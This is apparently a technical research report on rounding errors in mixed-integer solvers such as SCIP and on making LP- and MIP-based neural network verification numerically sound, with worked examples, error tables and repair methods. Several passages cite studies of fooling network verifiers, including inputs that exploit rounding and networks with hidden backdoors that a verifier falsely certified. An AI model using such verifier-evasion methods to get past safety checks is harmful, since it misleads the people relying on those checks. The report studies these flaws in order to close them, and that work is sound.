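The aim-200 result is the most worrying for anyone who wants a proof, because SCIP wrongly declared a single leaf infeasible and then reported that the whole problem had no solution. It did the same in the second run, with one wrong leaf among 9,534. On alu16_1, SCIP wrongly declared 46 leaves infeasible, but that problem has no solution, so none was lost.

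Cook and colleagues ran SCIP and CPLEX with various settings on aim-200, a problem from a 2010 solver competition. The results included both "infeasible" and a solution of value 177, which is impossible because the optimum is 200. This failure would be hard to predict from the problem's data, since the largest coefficient is only twice the smallest. Gleixner (2024) warns in *Numerics in LP and MIP solvers* that badly scaled or imprecise data are neither necessary nor sufficient for numerical trouble.

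The alu problems test designs for the arithmetic unit of a computer chip. A solution is a counterexample, a case in which the unit violates some property, so proving the problem infeasible proves that the unit has the property. On alu10_7, SCIP returned a false counterexample. An engineer can discover this kind of error by testing the counterexample on the design. But if a solver wrongly reports "infeasible", there is no counterexample to test, and a faulty design may pass.

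Hoen and Gleixner found that infeasible problems are especially prone to solution errors. When no true solution exists, the solver may still find a point that violates the constraints by less than its tolerance, and it then uses the value of that point to discard other subproblems.

### How many leaves need exact arithmetic?

The next table shows which check confirmed the leaves in the first run. The rows for missing bounds cover only problems where some variables have no finite bound.

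| Problems | Leaves | Floating-point | Nearby fractions | Exact basis solution | Exact LP | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, all | 19,952,937 | 93.76% | 2.93% | 0.46% | 2.85% | 0.00020% |
| Easy, missing bounds | 424,881 | 65.18% | 0.15% | 4.78% | 29.89% | 0.00024% |
| Difficult, all | 8,389,838 | 99.69% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.0054% |
| Difficult, missing bounds | 71,221 | 94.89% | 0.02% | 1.22% | 3.86% | 0.0014% |

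The floating-point column includes both leaves that bound-shift corrected and leaves that needed no correction, so it is not the success rate of bound-shift. Hoen and Gleixner don't report the two groups separately.

On the easy problems, missing bounds raise the share of leaves that need an exact LP solver from about 3% to 30%. But problems with missing bounds contribute only about 2% of the easy leaves, and floating-point checks confirm only about 94% of the rest. One likely reason is that many leaves have an exact bound equal to the value of the best known solution, so even a tiny correction makes the safe bound too low to discard them.

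The percentages weight every leaf equally, so a few problems with huge search trees can dominate them. Eifler and Gleixner averaged over problems instead. On the same difficult set, their revised exact solver called the exact LP solver 0.28 times per subproblem, whereas only 0.27% of the leaves in the table needed it. The two figures aren't directly comparable because their solver also solves some relaxations exactly to save time later. Still, a single difficult problem may need exact arithmetic for more than one leaf in 400.

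### Why a smaller tolerance isn't enough

Hoen and Gleixner repeated the experiment with a stricter feasibility tolerance, 10⁻⁹ instead of the default 10⁻⁶. This removed the gap error on dano3_4 and many of the solution errors. On six difficult problems, including aim-200 and three of the alu problems, SCIP now either found a solution that could be made exact or ran out of time. On alu16_7 and ns1859355, SCIP still accepted slightly infeasible points.

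The way SCIP measures violations may explain part of this. According to Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner (2024), in *MIP-DD*, SCIP accepts a point x for the constraint a·x ≤ b if

(a·x − b) / max(1, |b|, |a·x|) < δ,

where δ is the tolerance. The permitted violation therefore grows with the numbers in the constraint. The alu16 problems contain whole numbers of 4.3 billion or more. For a right-hand side of that size, the default tolerance permits a violation of about 4,300, and the tighter one still permits about 4. In the alu10 problems, the numbers go up to only one or two million, so the tighter tolerance permits a violation of at most about 0.002.

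With a smaller tolerance, SCIP also explored many more subproblems, which takes more time and creates more leaves where something can go wrong. On one problem, blend2, Hoen and Gleixner could no longer verify SCIP's result after tightening the tolerance.

### From error rates to safety claims

Wrong decisions were rare, at about one in 500,000 leaves on the easy problems and one in 18,000 on the difficult ones, but a branch-and-bound proof needs the decision at every leaf to be right. For example, *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports a computer proof about families of finite sets that divides one case into 38 subproblems, each with its own VIPR certificate. Proving the case requires all 38 certificates to be valid. They take up 14 GB, and the official checker needed 1,970 seconds of processor time to validate them.

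The share of problems with at least one wrong decision is therefore more relevant to a safety claim than the share of wrong leaves. In the first run, 2 of 57 easy problems and 25 of 50 difficult ones had at least one wrong decision. The errors were also concentrated in a few problems, with vpm2 accounting for 39 of the 40 wrong decisions on the easy set. Neither share is a good estimate for problems in general, since Cook and colleagues chose the easy set because SCIP could solve it and the difficult set because solvers had trouble with it. Numerical trouble also occurs outside their collection. Hoen and Gleixner note that 193 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 collection are labeled as numerically problematic.

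For feasible problems, repairing the proof may take little computation. Usually, fewer than ten leaves per problem failed the checks, so Hoen and Gleixner suggest running an ordinary solver first, verifying its leaves afterward, and passing only the failures to an exact solver. To compete with existing exact solvers, this approach would also have to cover problem simplification and cutting planes, which their study left out.

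These techniques can also introduce errors unrelated to rounding. The release reports for SCIP versions 8.0.1 to 8.1.1 list 51 bug fixes related to mixed-integer programming. Hoen and colleagues describe one bug in a routine that simplifies the problem before the search. It calculated the largest possible value of a sum as 153,600 instead of 313,600, which led to a wrong solution. A user had reported the bug more than three years before Hoen and colleagues traced its cause. A safe bound at each leaf would not have helped, because it would have been valid for the incorrectly simplified problem rather than the original.

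Benchmark results are an even weaker guide to how often bounds are wrong when someone wants the solver to fail. Cook and colleagues collected existing problems for both test sets and constructed none to exploit rounding errors, although the difficult set includes Neumaier's program, which he and Shcherbina published as an example of solvers failing. In an ordinary problem, a bound that is wrong by 10⁻⁶ matters only if it is that close to the value that decides the result. An adversary can search for inputs where the bound is that close. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and found images that changed a network's answer although the verifier had ruled such images out. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks designed to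 make verifiers give wrong results, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

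## Do the corrections apply to neural network verification?

Many neural network verifiers bound the margin with an LP or a MIP, so they can use the same corrections as general solvers. Bound-shift is even more dependable here, because a network with bounded inputs has no unbounded variables. But the corrections don't account for rounding errors that a verifier makes while turning the network into constraints. Such an error may make the program exclude something the network can do, and then even exact multipliers can give a false bound.

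### From a network to a linear program

Each neuron in a ReLU network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, sums the products and adds a constant to get s. It then outputs z = max(0, s). The permitted inputs usually form a box, meaning that each input has its own lower and upper limit.

Everything here is linear except the maximum. The LP has one variable for each input and two for each neuron, s and z, with an equation that defines s. Its treatment of the maximum depends on the neuron bounds l and u, which are proven lower and upper limits on s over all permitted inputs. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off and z = 0. If l is at least 0, it is always on and z = s. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided, and the LP uses three inequalities known as the triangle relaxation:

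z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of z against s, the inequalities enclose the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The third inequality gives the upper side, a line with slope u/(u − l) and intercept −lu/(u − l). *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that this triangle is the smallest convex region containing every pair (s, z) that the neuron can produce for s between l and u.

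The LP minimises the margin over everything the network can do and some things it can't, so its optimum is a lower bound on the true minimum margin.

For example, take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], two neurons with outputs z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a margin of 3.5 − z₁ − z₂. Both s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so the upper side of each triangle is z ≤ 0.5s + 1. Adding the two upper sides gives

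z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0.5(s₁ + s₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

so the margin is at least 0.5. This is the optimum of the LP.

The true minimum is 1.5. If both neurons are on, their outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, its output is at most 2. Interval arithmetic alone would give −0.5, because it allows both neurons to output 2 at once. The LP can prove that the margin is positive because its constraints tie both neurons to the same inputs.

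### One binary variable per undecided neuron

A MIP can describe the network exactly. It gives each undecided neuron a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and replaces the upper side of the triangle with two inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ s − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the first and third inequalities force z to be 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0. Gokavarapu proves that this encoding is exact if l and u are valid.

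Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again. Multiplying the third inequality by −l and the fourth by u, both positive, and adding the results cancels δ and leaves (u − l)z ≤ u(s − l). So the relaxation at the root of the search tree proves a bound of 0.5 for the two-neuron network, the same as the LP.

### Why bound-shift always gives a finite bound

The missing variable bounds that often defeat bound-shift on general problems can't occur in a network whose inputs lie in a bounded box.

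We get the smallest possible value l of s for a neuron in the first layer by taking the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The opposite limits give the largest value, u. The output z then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). These are the input limits for the next layer, and we repeat the calculation through the last layer. Each δ already lies between 0 and 1, so every variable has two finite bounds unless the numbers grow beyond the range of double precision, which ends near 10³⁰⁸.

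Suppose the solver returns a multiplier of 0.999 instead of 1 for the upper side of the first triangle, and gets everything else right. The weighted constraints then give

0.999z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.999 − 0.0005s₁.

The uncorrected dual value treats the small leftover terms as zero. This gives an upper bound of 2.999 on the sum of the outputs and a lower bound of 0.501 on the margin, which is above the LP's optimum. Bound-shift assumes the worst case for the leftover terms. Since z₁ is at most 2 and s₁ is at least −2, these terms total at most 0.001 × 2 + 0.0005 × 2 = 0.003, so the safe bound on the margin is 0.501 − 0.003 = 0.498. Without limits on z₁ and s₁, the safe bound would be minus infinity.

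The incorrect bound of 0.501 would have done no harm, because the network's true minimum is 1.5. Small errors are often harmless in this way because the triangle relaxation is loose, but a verifier can't rely on that. Branching tightens the relaxation. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the LP describes the network exactly in that branch, so a bound above the LP's minimum is also above the network's minimum there.

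The correction also takes little computation for a network. Most entries of A are the network's weights, so computing Aᵀy with rounding in both directions is about as much work as running the network on two inputs. On large networks the neuron bounds can become very wide, and then the corrected bound, though finite, may be too weak to be useful.

### The neuron bounds need their own proofs

The neuron bounds appear in both the correction and the program's constraints. If the bounds are wrong, the program leaves out inputs that the verifier is supposed to check.

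Suppose a verifier wrongly computes an upper bound of 0.5 instead of 2 for both neurons in the example. The constraint z ≤ uδ then limits each output to 0.5, and the MIP gives a lower bound of 2.5 on the margin. But for the input (1, 0), both outputs are 1 and the margin is 1.5. If the multipliers are exact, the residual is zero and bound-shift subtracts nothing.

Some encodings use a single large constant for all neurons instead of separate bounds for each. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that NSVerify, which uses such an encoding, is sound only if the constant is large enough. The survey suggests computing a safe value from bounds on all the neurons, for instance with interval arithmetic.

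A tiny error can matter if it changes whether a neuron counts as decided. If the true upper bound is 10⁻⁹ but rounding makes it −10⁻⁹, the verifier sets z to 0 and removes the neuron from the program. The neuron's output is then wrong by at most 10⁻⁹, but if the next layer multiplies it by a weight of 10⁹, the error can reach 1. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a weight, but someone who wants to fool a verifier can choose it.

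Interval arithmetic with outward rounding gives proven bounds, but in deep networks they are often loose. Verifiers therefore tighten them by minimising and maximising s for one neuron at a time, which can leave the bounds unproven. Szász and colleagues describe how MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, starts with outward-rounded intervals and then refines them by solving LPs and MIPs with Gurobi, a commercial floating-point solver. They also hid backdoors in two networks, and MIPVerify failed to detect them. It falsely certified that 97% of the test images would keep their correct label under any permitted change. They don't show that the refined neuron bounds caused this failure.

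Bound-shift can make the refined bounds safe too. Each neuron needs two LPs, one minimising s and one minimising −s, and each LP needs its own correction. The verifier has to work layer by layer, because the LP for a neuron in the third layer contains triangles from the first two, and those triangles depend on earlier neuron bounds. If a corrected bound is worse than the interval bound, the verifier can keep the interval bound, since both are valid.

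### The triangle has to be rounded outward

Even with correct neuron bounds, rounding can shift the upper side of a triangle so that it cuts off a value the neuron really takes. Suppose s lies between −2 and 1, and the verifier computes with three decimal places. The exact slope is 1/3, which rounds to 0.333. The intercept is −l times the slope, so the verifier computes 2 × 0.333 = 0.666. The LP then contains

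z ≤ 0.333s + 0.666.

At s = 1 the neuron outputs 1, but this inequality allows at most 0.999. Let the margin be 0.9995 − z. Its true minimum is −0.0005, so the property is false. The LP gives a minimum of 0.9995 − 0.999 = 0.0005, so the verifier wrongly certifies the property. The multiplier is exactly 1, the dual residual is zero, and an exact LP solver would give the same answer. No dual correction can help, because the LP is no longer a relaxation of the network.

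Rounding both numbers up doesn't fix this. With a slope of 0.334 and an intercept of 0.667, the line is high enough at s = 1, but at s = −2 its value is −0.001. The neuron outputs 0 there, so the inequality again excludes the neuron's true output.

The verifier can safely choose any nearby slope a if it then makes the intercept large enough for both ends. The intercept must be at least −al to keep the line from falling below 0 at s = l, and at least u − au to keep it from falling below u at s = u. With a slope of 0.333, these values are 0.666 and 0.667, so the intercept must be at least 0.667. In floating-point arithmetic, the verifier rounds both values up and takes the larger one. Checking the two ends is enough because the ReLU function is convex, so a line that is high enough at both ends is high enough everywhere between them.

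A verifier can also avoid the division by keeping δ as a continuous variable between 0 and 1. The coefficients are then l and u, which are already floating-point numbers if the verifier computed them by outward rounding. This describes the same triangle with no rounding error, but adds a variable and a constraint for each undecided neuron.

Rounding a whole relaxation outward is practical on large networks, though it takes more memory and time. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes a verifier that passes linear bounds through the layers without an LP solver and stores each coefficient as an interval. Using intervals doubles the memory, more than doubles the number of operations, and rules out standard linear algebra libraries.

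### Every leaf needs its own multipliers

In the two-neuron example, the LP is enough to prove that the margin is positive. Suppose the property instead requires the margin to stay above 1. This is true, but correcting the root program can't prove it, because no multipliers for that program give a bound above 0.5. The solver has to branch. If it splits on δ₁ first and then on δ₂ where neuron 1 is on, it gets three leaves:

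| Leaf | What the constraints imply | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| δ₁ = 0 | z₁ = 0 and z₂ ≤ 0.5s₂ + 1 ≤ 2 | 1.5 |
| δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 0 | z₁ = s₁ ≤ 2 and z₂ = 0 | 1.5 |
| δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 1 | z₁ + z₂ = s₁ + s₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2 | 1.5 |

Each row uses different constraints, so each leaf needs different multipliers. The last leaf's multipliers rely on z ≤ s − l(1 − δ), which becomes z ≤ s when δ is 1. In the first leaf, where δ₁ is 0, the same multipliers give a lower bound of only −2.5 on the margin.

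The leaves also have to cover every case. The input (1, 0) turns both neurons on and gives the smallest margin, but it belongs only to the last leaf. If the solver lost that leaf, the bounds on the other two could be valid and still prove nothing about this input. A complete proof must therefore record the splits as well as the multipliers. N undecided neurons have up to 2ᴺ combinations of on and off, although one leaf can cover many of them. The verifier never splits a neuron it treats as decided, so only the neuron bound rules out the case it skips.

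Verification can tolerate corrections better than ordinary optimisation, where many leaves have bounds with no room for a correction. A verifier only has to show that the margin is positive. If the true margin in a leaf is 0.2, a correction of 0.001 doesn't change the result, as long as the LP solver doesn't stop as soon as its bound passes zero.

### Which solvers give access to the leaves?

Most MIP solvers compute multipliers at each subproblem but don't make them easy to obtain. Gurobi provides dual values only for convex models without integer variables. After solving a MIP, a user can fix the integer variables at their best values and solve the remaining LP, but this gives multipliers for only one combination of on and off neurons. Greg Glockner of Gurobi recommended this workaround in reply to a question on a user forum (Fabio, 2010, *GRB.DoubleAttr.RC and GRB.DoubleAttr.Pi in MIP*).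 Glockner added in 2012 that callbacks, which are functions the user supplies for the solver to run during the search, can't access the dual values either.

FICO's solver Xpress offers more. FICO's *XPRSaddcbnodelpsolved* documents a callback that runs after Xpress solves the relaxation at a node and before it adds cuts there. FICO's *XPRSgetcallbackduals* documents a routine that returns dual values inside callbacks. These values always refer to the constraints that the user entered, even if Xpress has simplified the problem, but they are not available in every callback.

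CPLEX is harder to use for this purpose. In *Branching context and dual values*, Rubin (2020) asked whether the newer callbacks in CPLEX 20.1 could return dual values, and was told they couldn't. An older C routine returns the LP at the current node, which may offer a way to read the multipliers. But according to IBM's *MIP callback switch between original model and reduced, presolved model*, this LP always comes from the presolved model, the simplified version that the solver creates before the search. IBM's *CPXXuncrushpi and CPXuncrushpi* describes a routine that converts multipliers back to the original constraints, but it is meant for linear programs.

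Presolve and cuts cause different problems for a correction. Presolve may remove constraints or tighten the coefficients l and u, using floating-point arithmetic. Multipliers for the simplified program must then be converted to multipliers for the original. The conversion can be inexact, because any nonnegative multipliers on the original inequalities give a valid bound, but the bound may be weaker because the original program is looser. For cuts, a user can set the multipliers to zero, which also gives a valid bound but loses any improvement from the cuts. Keeping the cuts requires a proof that each one is valid. Solvers also close some subproblems by constraint propagation before solving an LP, so those subproblems have no multipliers.

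The open-source solver SCIP gives the most access. Hoen and Gleixner were able to recheck every leaf of its search trees, and the docs.rs page *SCIProwGetDualfarkas* documents a function that returns the entries of the Farkas vector when a relaxation is infeasible. Presolve limits access here too. Calandrini (2025) reported on the SCIP mailing list, in *Access Dual Values with SCIP*, that the solver returned dual values for an LP only with presolve switched off, which made it slower.

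SCIP's exact mode can write all the leaves and splits to a certificate. SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode* says a separate script has to complete the certificate if cuts are on, as they are by default. SCIP can't certify presolve for a network, because s and z are continuous, so a user who wants a complete proof would have to switch presolve off.

### Building the tree outside the solver

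A program that does its own branching needs only an LP solver at each leaf, and LP solvers do return multipliers. *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers* (Szeider, 2026) uses this approach to produce certificates with Gurobi. Its tool, Vorc, first lets Gurobi solve the whole problem at full speed, then runs its own branch and bound to prove the result, with presolve switched off for the individual LPs.

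Vorc rounds each multiplier to a nearby fraction, at first with a denominator of at most a million. It adds up the constraints exactly and uses the variable bounds to correct any difference between the sum and the objective, as bound-shift does. If the result isn't a valid derivation, Vorc allows larger denominators, up to 10¹⁸. Szeider found that denominators of at most a million were enough for the vast majority of subproblems.

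Szeider compared Vorc with SCIP's exact mode on general integer programs, not on neural networks. Of 74 generated problems, both tools certified 69, and Vorc's certificates were 14.4 times smaller on average. On the 223 MIPLIB benchmark problems, with a one-hour limit, Vorc solved 21 and SCIP solved 33. Only seven were solved by both. For markshare_4_0, Vorc took 52 minutes and wrote a certificate of about a gigabyte, and SCIP's certificate was nearly five times that size.

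This design seems well suited to networks, where every variable has the finite bounds that the repair needs. Szeider warns that continuous variables can make it hard to find an exactly feasible solution, but a proof that the margin is positive doesn't need one. However, Vorc often closes a leaf by rounding a fractional bound up to the next whole number. A network's margin doesn't have to be a whole number, so a verifier couldn't do this and might need more leaves.

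### Have rigorous solvers been tried on networks?

No one seems to have published results from running a network verification problem on an exact mixed-integer solver, so there are no problem sizes or solving times to report. The slowdowns measured on MIPLIB are not a substitute, because network programs always have finite variable bounds, which favours bound-shift, but often have dense layers, which make exact LP solving slow.

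*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early verifier that extends the simplex method to ReLU constraints. Solvers of this type normally use exact arithmetic, but this one uses floating-point arithmetic because exact computation is usually at least ten times slower. It includes safeguards that keep rounding errors small, but *Reluplex* leaves a real guarantee for future work.

Gokavarapu's 2025 paper proposes that verifiers record exact multipliers for each step, including changes to neuron bounds, so that a separate program can check them. It proves that an infeasible leaf with d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The paper supports the proposal with proofs and small worked examples.

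The closest experiment uses interval arithmetic rather than LPs or MIPs. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (July 2026), Tsao and Talbot presented JET, a solver that passes outward-rounded intervals forward and backward through the network and splits the input box when the intervals are too wide. They tested it on nine problems from a verification competition, each with a single hidden layer, with a limit of five minutes per problem. JET solved two of the three smallest, both by finding an input that violated the property. It ran out of time on the other seven and proved no properties. Intervals ignore relationships between neurons that an LP captures, so this result is weak evidence of how a corrected LP would perform.

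Anyone who wanted to try an exact solver could start with *verify nn*, a public verifier built on SCIP that comes with test problems. Its additions to SCIP would not run in exact mode unless someone made them safe and marked them as safe. It would be simpler to write the MIP to a file, since Hojny and colleagues list several common formats that SCIP can read exactly. The file would have to contain the exact weights. If a network stores one third in single precision, the stored weight is exactly 11,184,811/33,554,432. An exact solver that reads 0.333333343 instead would prove its result for a slightly different network.

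## How much tightness is lost on large networks, and can it be regained?

On a network with 50,000 neurons, bound-shift could in theory lower the bound on the margin by as much as 1, enough to change many verdicts. The real loss is probably much smaller, and a verifier can avoid most of it by recomputing some of the multipliers from the network's weights. No one seems to have measured the loss on verification LPs, so estimates have to come from the loss formula and related experiments.

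### An error budget for a network

By the loss formula, each hidden variable lowers the bound by at most the error in its reduced cost times the width of its range. As an illustrative worst case, take a network with 50,000 hidden neurons. It has 100,000 hidden variables, since each neuron has an s and a z. Suppose that every range has width 10 and that every reduced cost is wrong by 10⁻⁶ in the harmful direction. The loss is then

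100,000 × 10 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.

With errors of 10⁻⁹, it is 0.001.

Whether the lost tightness matters depends on the margins. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities by taking exponentials. If only two labels are in contention, a margin of 1 gives the correct label a probability of about 73%, and a margin of 5 gives it about 99%. The smallest margin over all permitted inputs is lower than the margin on the original image, and the verifier's bound on that smallest margin is lower still. If the bounds for 10,000 images were spread evenly between −5 and 5, a loss of 1 would change the verdict on 1,000 images, and a loss of 0.001 would change it on one.

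The worst case is unlikely with a simplex solver. It finds its multipliers by solving equations that set the reduced cost to zero for every variable strictly between its bounds, so these reduced costs are wrong only by rounding errors, normally far below 10⁻⁶. The tolerance mainly affects variables at one of their bounds, because it allows their reduced costs to have slightly the wrong sign.

### Why depth matters

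In a deep network, the hidden ranges can become very wide. Interval arithmetic gives s a range as wide as the sum of the ranges feeding into it, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to 5, its range can be five times as wide as those in the layer before. If this happens in every layer and the inputs have ranges 0.1 wide, the ranges in the tenth layer can be about 980,000 wide. With 1,000 neurons in that layer, its s variables could loosen the bound by nearly 1 even if each reduced cost is wrong by only 10⁻⁹.

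*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in later layers even looser. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a measured example of this compounding for the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input. Simple formulas overestimated the norm by 4 to 16 times per hidden layer, which inflated the product over all layers by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

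But wide ranges also loosen the triangle relaxation, usually by much more than the correction loosens the bound. If s lies between −w/2 and w/2, the triangle allows an output of w/4 at s = 0, where the true output is zero. If the margin depends on that output with a coefficient of −0.01, the relaxation can lose up to 0.0025w. Correcting a reduced-cost error of 10⁻⁹ loses at most 10⁻⁹w. So if the ranges are wide enough to make the correction large, the LP bound is probably too loose to prove the property even without it.

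Neurons that are always on are an exception, because they have no triangle but can still have a wide range. Branching fixes more and more neurons this way, so deep in the search tree the correction may be the main source of looseness, unless the verifier recomputes the ranges after each split.

### What single precision changes

Computing the correction in single precision can make the bound too loose to be useful, although many networks store their weights in single precision and graphics processors are much faster in it than in double. A variable that feeds 1,000 neurons has a reduced cost that is a sum of about 1,000 products. If the absolute values of these products add up to 1, the rounding error can reach about 1,000 × 2⁻²⁴, or 6 × 10⁻⁵. For 100,000 variables with ranges of width 10, the bound can loosen by up to 60. In double precision, the corresponding loss is about 10⁻⁷.

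A verifier can use single precision to find the multipliers and double precision to compute the bound. Double precision can represent every single-precision number exactly, as well as the product of any two, because 24 + 24 binary digits fit into 53. Only the additions therefore cause rounding errors. But this doesn't remove the solver's errors, which are likely to be larger if it ran in single precision.

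### Repairing the multipliers layer by layer

Bound-shift treats a network like any other LP. But in a network's equations, each layer depends only on the one before it, and a verifier can use this structure to choose multipliers that give every hidden variable a reduced cost of zero.

It starts from the margin, written as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and works backward one layer at a time:

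1. Let a be the coefficient on a neuron's output z. If a is negative, replace z by the upper side of the triangle, ks + t, where k = u/(u − l) and t = −lu/(u − l). If a is positive, replace z by αs for some α between 0 and 1. This is valid because z ≥ s and z ≥ 0 together imply z ≥ αs. If the neuron is always on or always off, replace z by s or by 0.
2. Each s now has a coefficient of ak or aα (or a, if the neuron is always on). Replace s by the weighted sum that defines it. The expression then contains only the outputs of the previous layer.

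None of these replacements can raise the expression, so it is still a lower bound on the margin. After the first hidden layer, the inputs are the only variables left. Setting each input to the end of its range that makes the expression smaller gives the final bound.

In the LP, the size of a is either the multiplier on the upper side of the triangle or the sum of the multipliers on z ≥ s and z ≥ 0. The coefficient on s is, up to sign, the multiplier on the equation that defines s. The verifier needs only α from the LP solver, because the weights and neuron bounds determine everything else. To get α, it can divide the solver's multiplier on z ≥ s by a and clip the result to [0, 1].

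The two-neuron network shows the difference. Its margin is 3.5 − z₁ − z₂, and the LP's optimum is 0.5. The correct multiplier on each of the equations s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂ is 0.5. Suppose the solver returns 0.501 for the first one. The weighted constraints then give

3.5 − z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1.5 + 0.001s₁ − 1.001x₁ − 0.001x₂.

Since s₁ can be as low as −2 and both inputs can be as high as 1, bound-shift gives 1.5 − 0.002 − 1.001 − 0.001 = 0.496. The layered repair replaces the solver's 0.501 with 0.5, the value required by the coefficient of −1 on z₁ and the slope of 0.5 on the triangle's upper side. The term with s₁ then disappears, and the bound is 0.5 again. The repair also restores 0.5 in the earlier example, where a multiplier of 0.999 on the triangle reduced the bound to 0.498.

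Rounding makes the backward pass slightly inexact. To account for this, the verifier can run the pass in ordinary double precision, treat the results as fixed multipliers, and then apply bound-shift to them with outward rounding. This reduces the error in each hidden reduced cost from about 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹³, so the worst-case loss over the 100,000 variables falls from 1 to about 10⁻⁷. The repair takes about as much computation as one multiplication by Aᵀ.

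Some software cannot round in a chosen direction. Tsao and Talbot note that PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, offers no control over rounding. A program can instead round to nearest and subtract a proven limit on the rounding error. Murray does this for spectral norms. Exact fractions took tens of hours for the first layer of one network, while double precision with tracked errors took 19.5 seconds for all the layers. The results agreed to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per layer.

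### Bounds that hold for any multipliers

Researchers had developed both calculations for networks by 2018, though to gain speed rather than to protect against rounding. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) wanted to train networks that are easy to verify. That requires a bound for every training image and every wrong label, and solving an LP for each would take too long. They proved that the LP's dual can be written as a network that runs backward, with one free number α between 0 and 1 for each undecided neuron. Any choice of α gives a valid bound, so a single backward pass can replace the LP solver.

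They set α to u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side, and used the same pass to compute the neuron bounds layer by layer. With this method, they trained a handwritten-digit classifier and proved that its error rate stays below 5.8% if an attacker changes each pixel by less than 0.1.

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) leaves the multipliers unconstrained. Each hidden output then has a nonzero reduced cost, and the paper's formula multiplies that cost by whichever end of the output's range is worse. This is bound-shift applied to a network. With the multiplier of 0.501 in the two-neuron example, the formula also gives 0.496.

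To handle s, their method finds the worst case over the true ReLU function instead of the LP's triangle. This takes little computation because the worst value always occurs at l, 0 or u. Rounding can't misplace the triangle's upper side, because the method doesn't use it. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the best multipliers still give exactly the LP's optimum.

With free multipliers, finding the best bound is a convex problem that a simple iterative method can solve, but stopping early leaves reduced costs that are multiplied by the hidden ranges. The backward pass leaves no such reduced costs, but Dvijotham and colleagues point out that finding the best α is not a convex problem.

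*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) states that most standard LP relaxations give a valid bound only if the solver reaches the optimum, and presents methods that can stop at any time and still give a valid bound. A corrected bound is also valid if the solver stops before the optimum.

More recent verifiers extend the idea to tighter relaxations. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) derives a bound that holds for any nonnegative multipliers when the inputs lie in both a ball and a box. The theorems behind these bounds assume exact arithmetic, so a program still has to control rounding when it computes a bound.

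### What the repair may give up

The layered repair always gives a valid bound, but a poor choice of α can make it weak. Suppose the margin of the two-neuron network is 2.5 + z₁ − z₂ instead. The coefficient on z₁ is now positive, and the backward pass gives

margin ≥ 1.5 + (α − 0.5)x₁ + (α + 0.5)x₂.

The bound equals the true minimum, 0.5, for any α from 0 to 0.5. It falls to 0.498 at α = 0.501 and to −0.5 at α = 1, where it is too low to prove anything.

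By the loss formula, an optimal α leaves no loss apart from rounding. Otherwise, loss can come from wrong coefficients on the inputs or from positive multipliers on constraints that are not tight at the optimum. Errors in the input coefficients add relatively little loss because the input ranges are narrow. In one of Murray's comparisons, each of a colour image's 3,072 input values can change by about 0.0025 in either direction, so the widths of all the input ranges add up to about 16. The widths of the hidden ranges in the illustrative network add up to a million. However, an error in α in a late layer passes through the weights of all the earlier layers and may be much larger by the time it reaches the inputs.

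Salman and colleagues estimated how much tightness a fixed choice of α loses. They compared the LP's optimum with the bound from Wong and Kolter's backward pass on networks that classify handwritten digits. The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The percentages are upper limits on the share of test images that an attacker could get misclassified, so lower is better. The MIP solver had an hour per problem and didn't always finish.

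| Training | Largest change per pixel | MIP | LP | Backward pass with fixed α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacked images | 0.05 | 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| For easy verification | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For easy verification | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

Across all 11 tested settings, the fixed choice of α was between 1 and 10 percentage points worse than the LP. This gap overstates the effect of α because the backward pass also used looser neuron bounds. A repair that takes α from a nearly optimal LP solution should come much closer to the LP results. If its bound is too loose, the verifier can try other values of α and keep the best bound, since each value gives a valid one.

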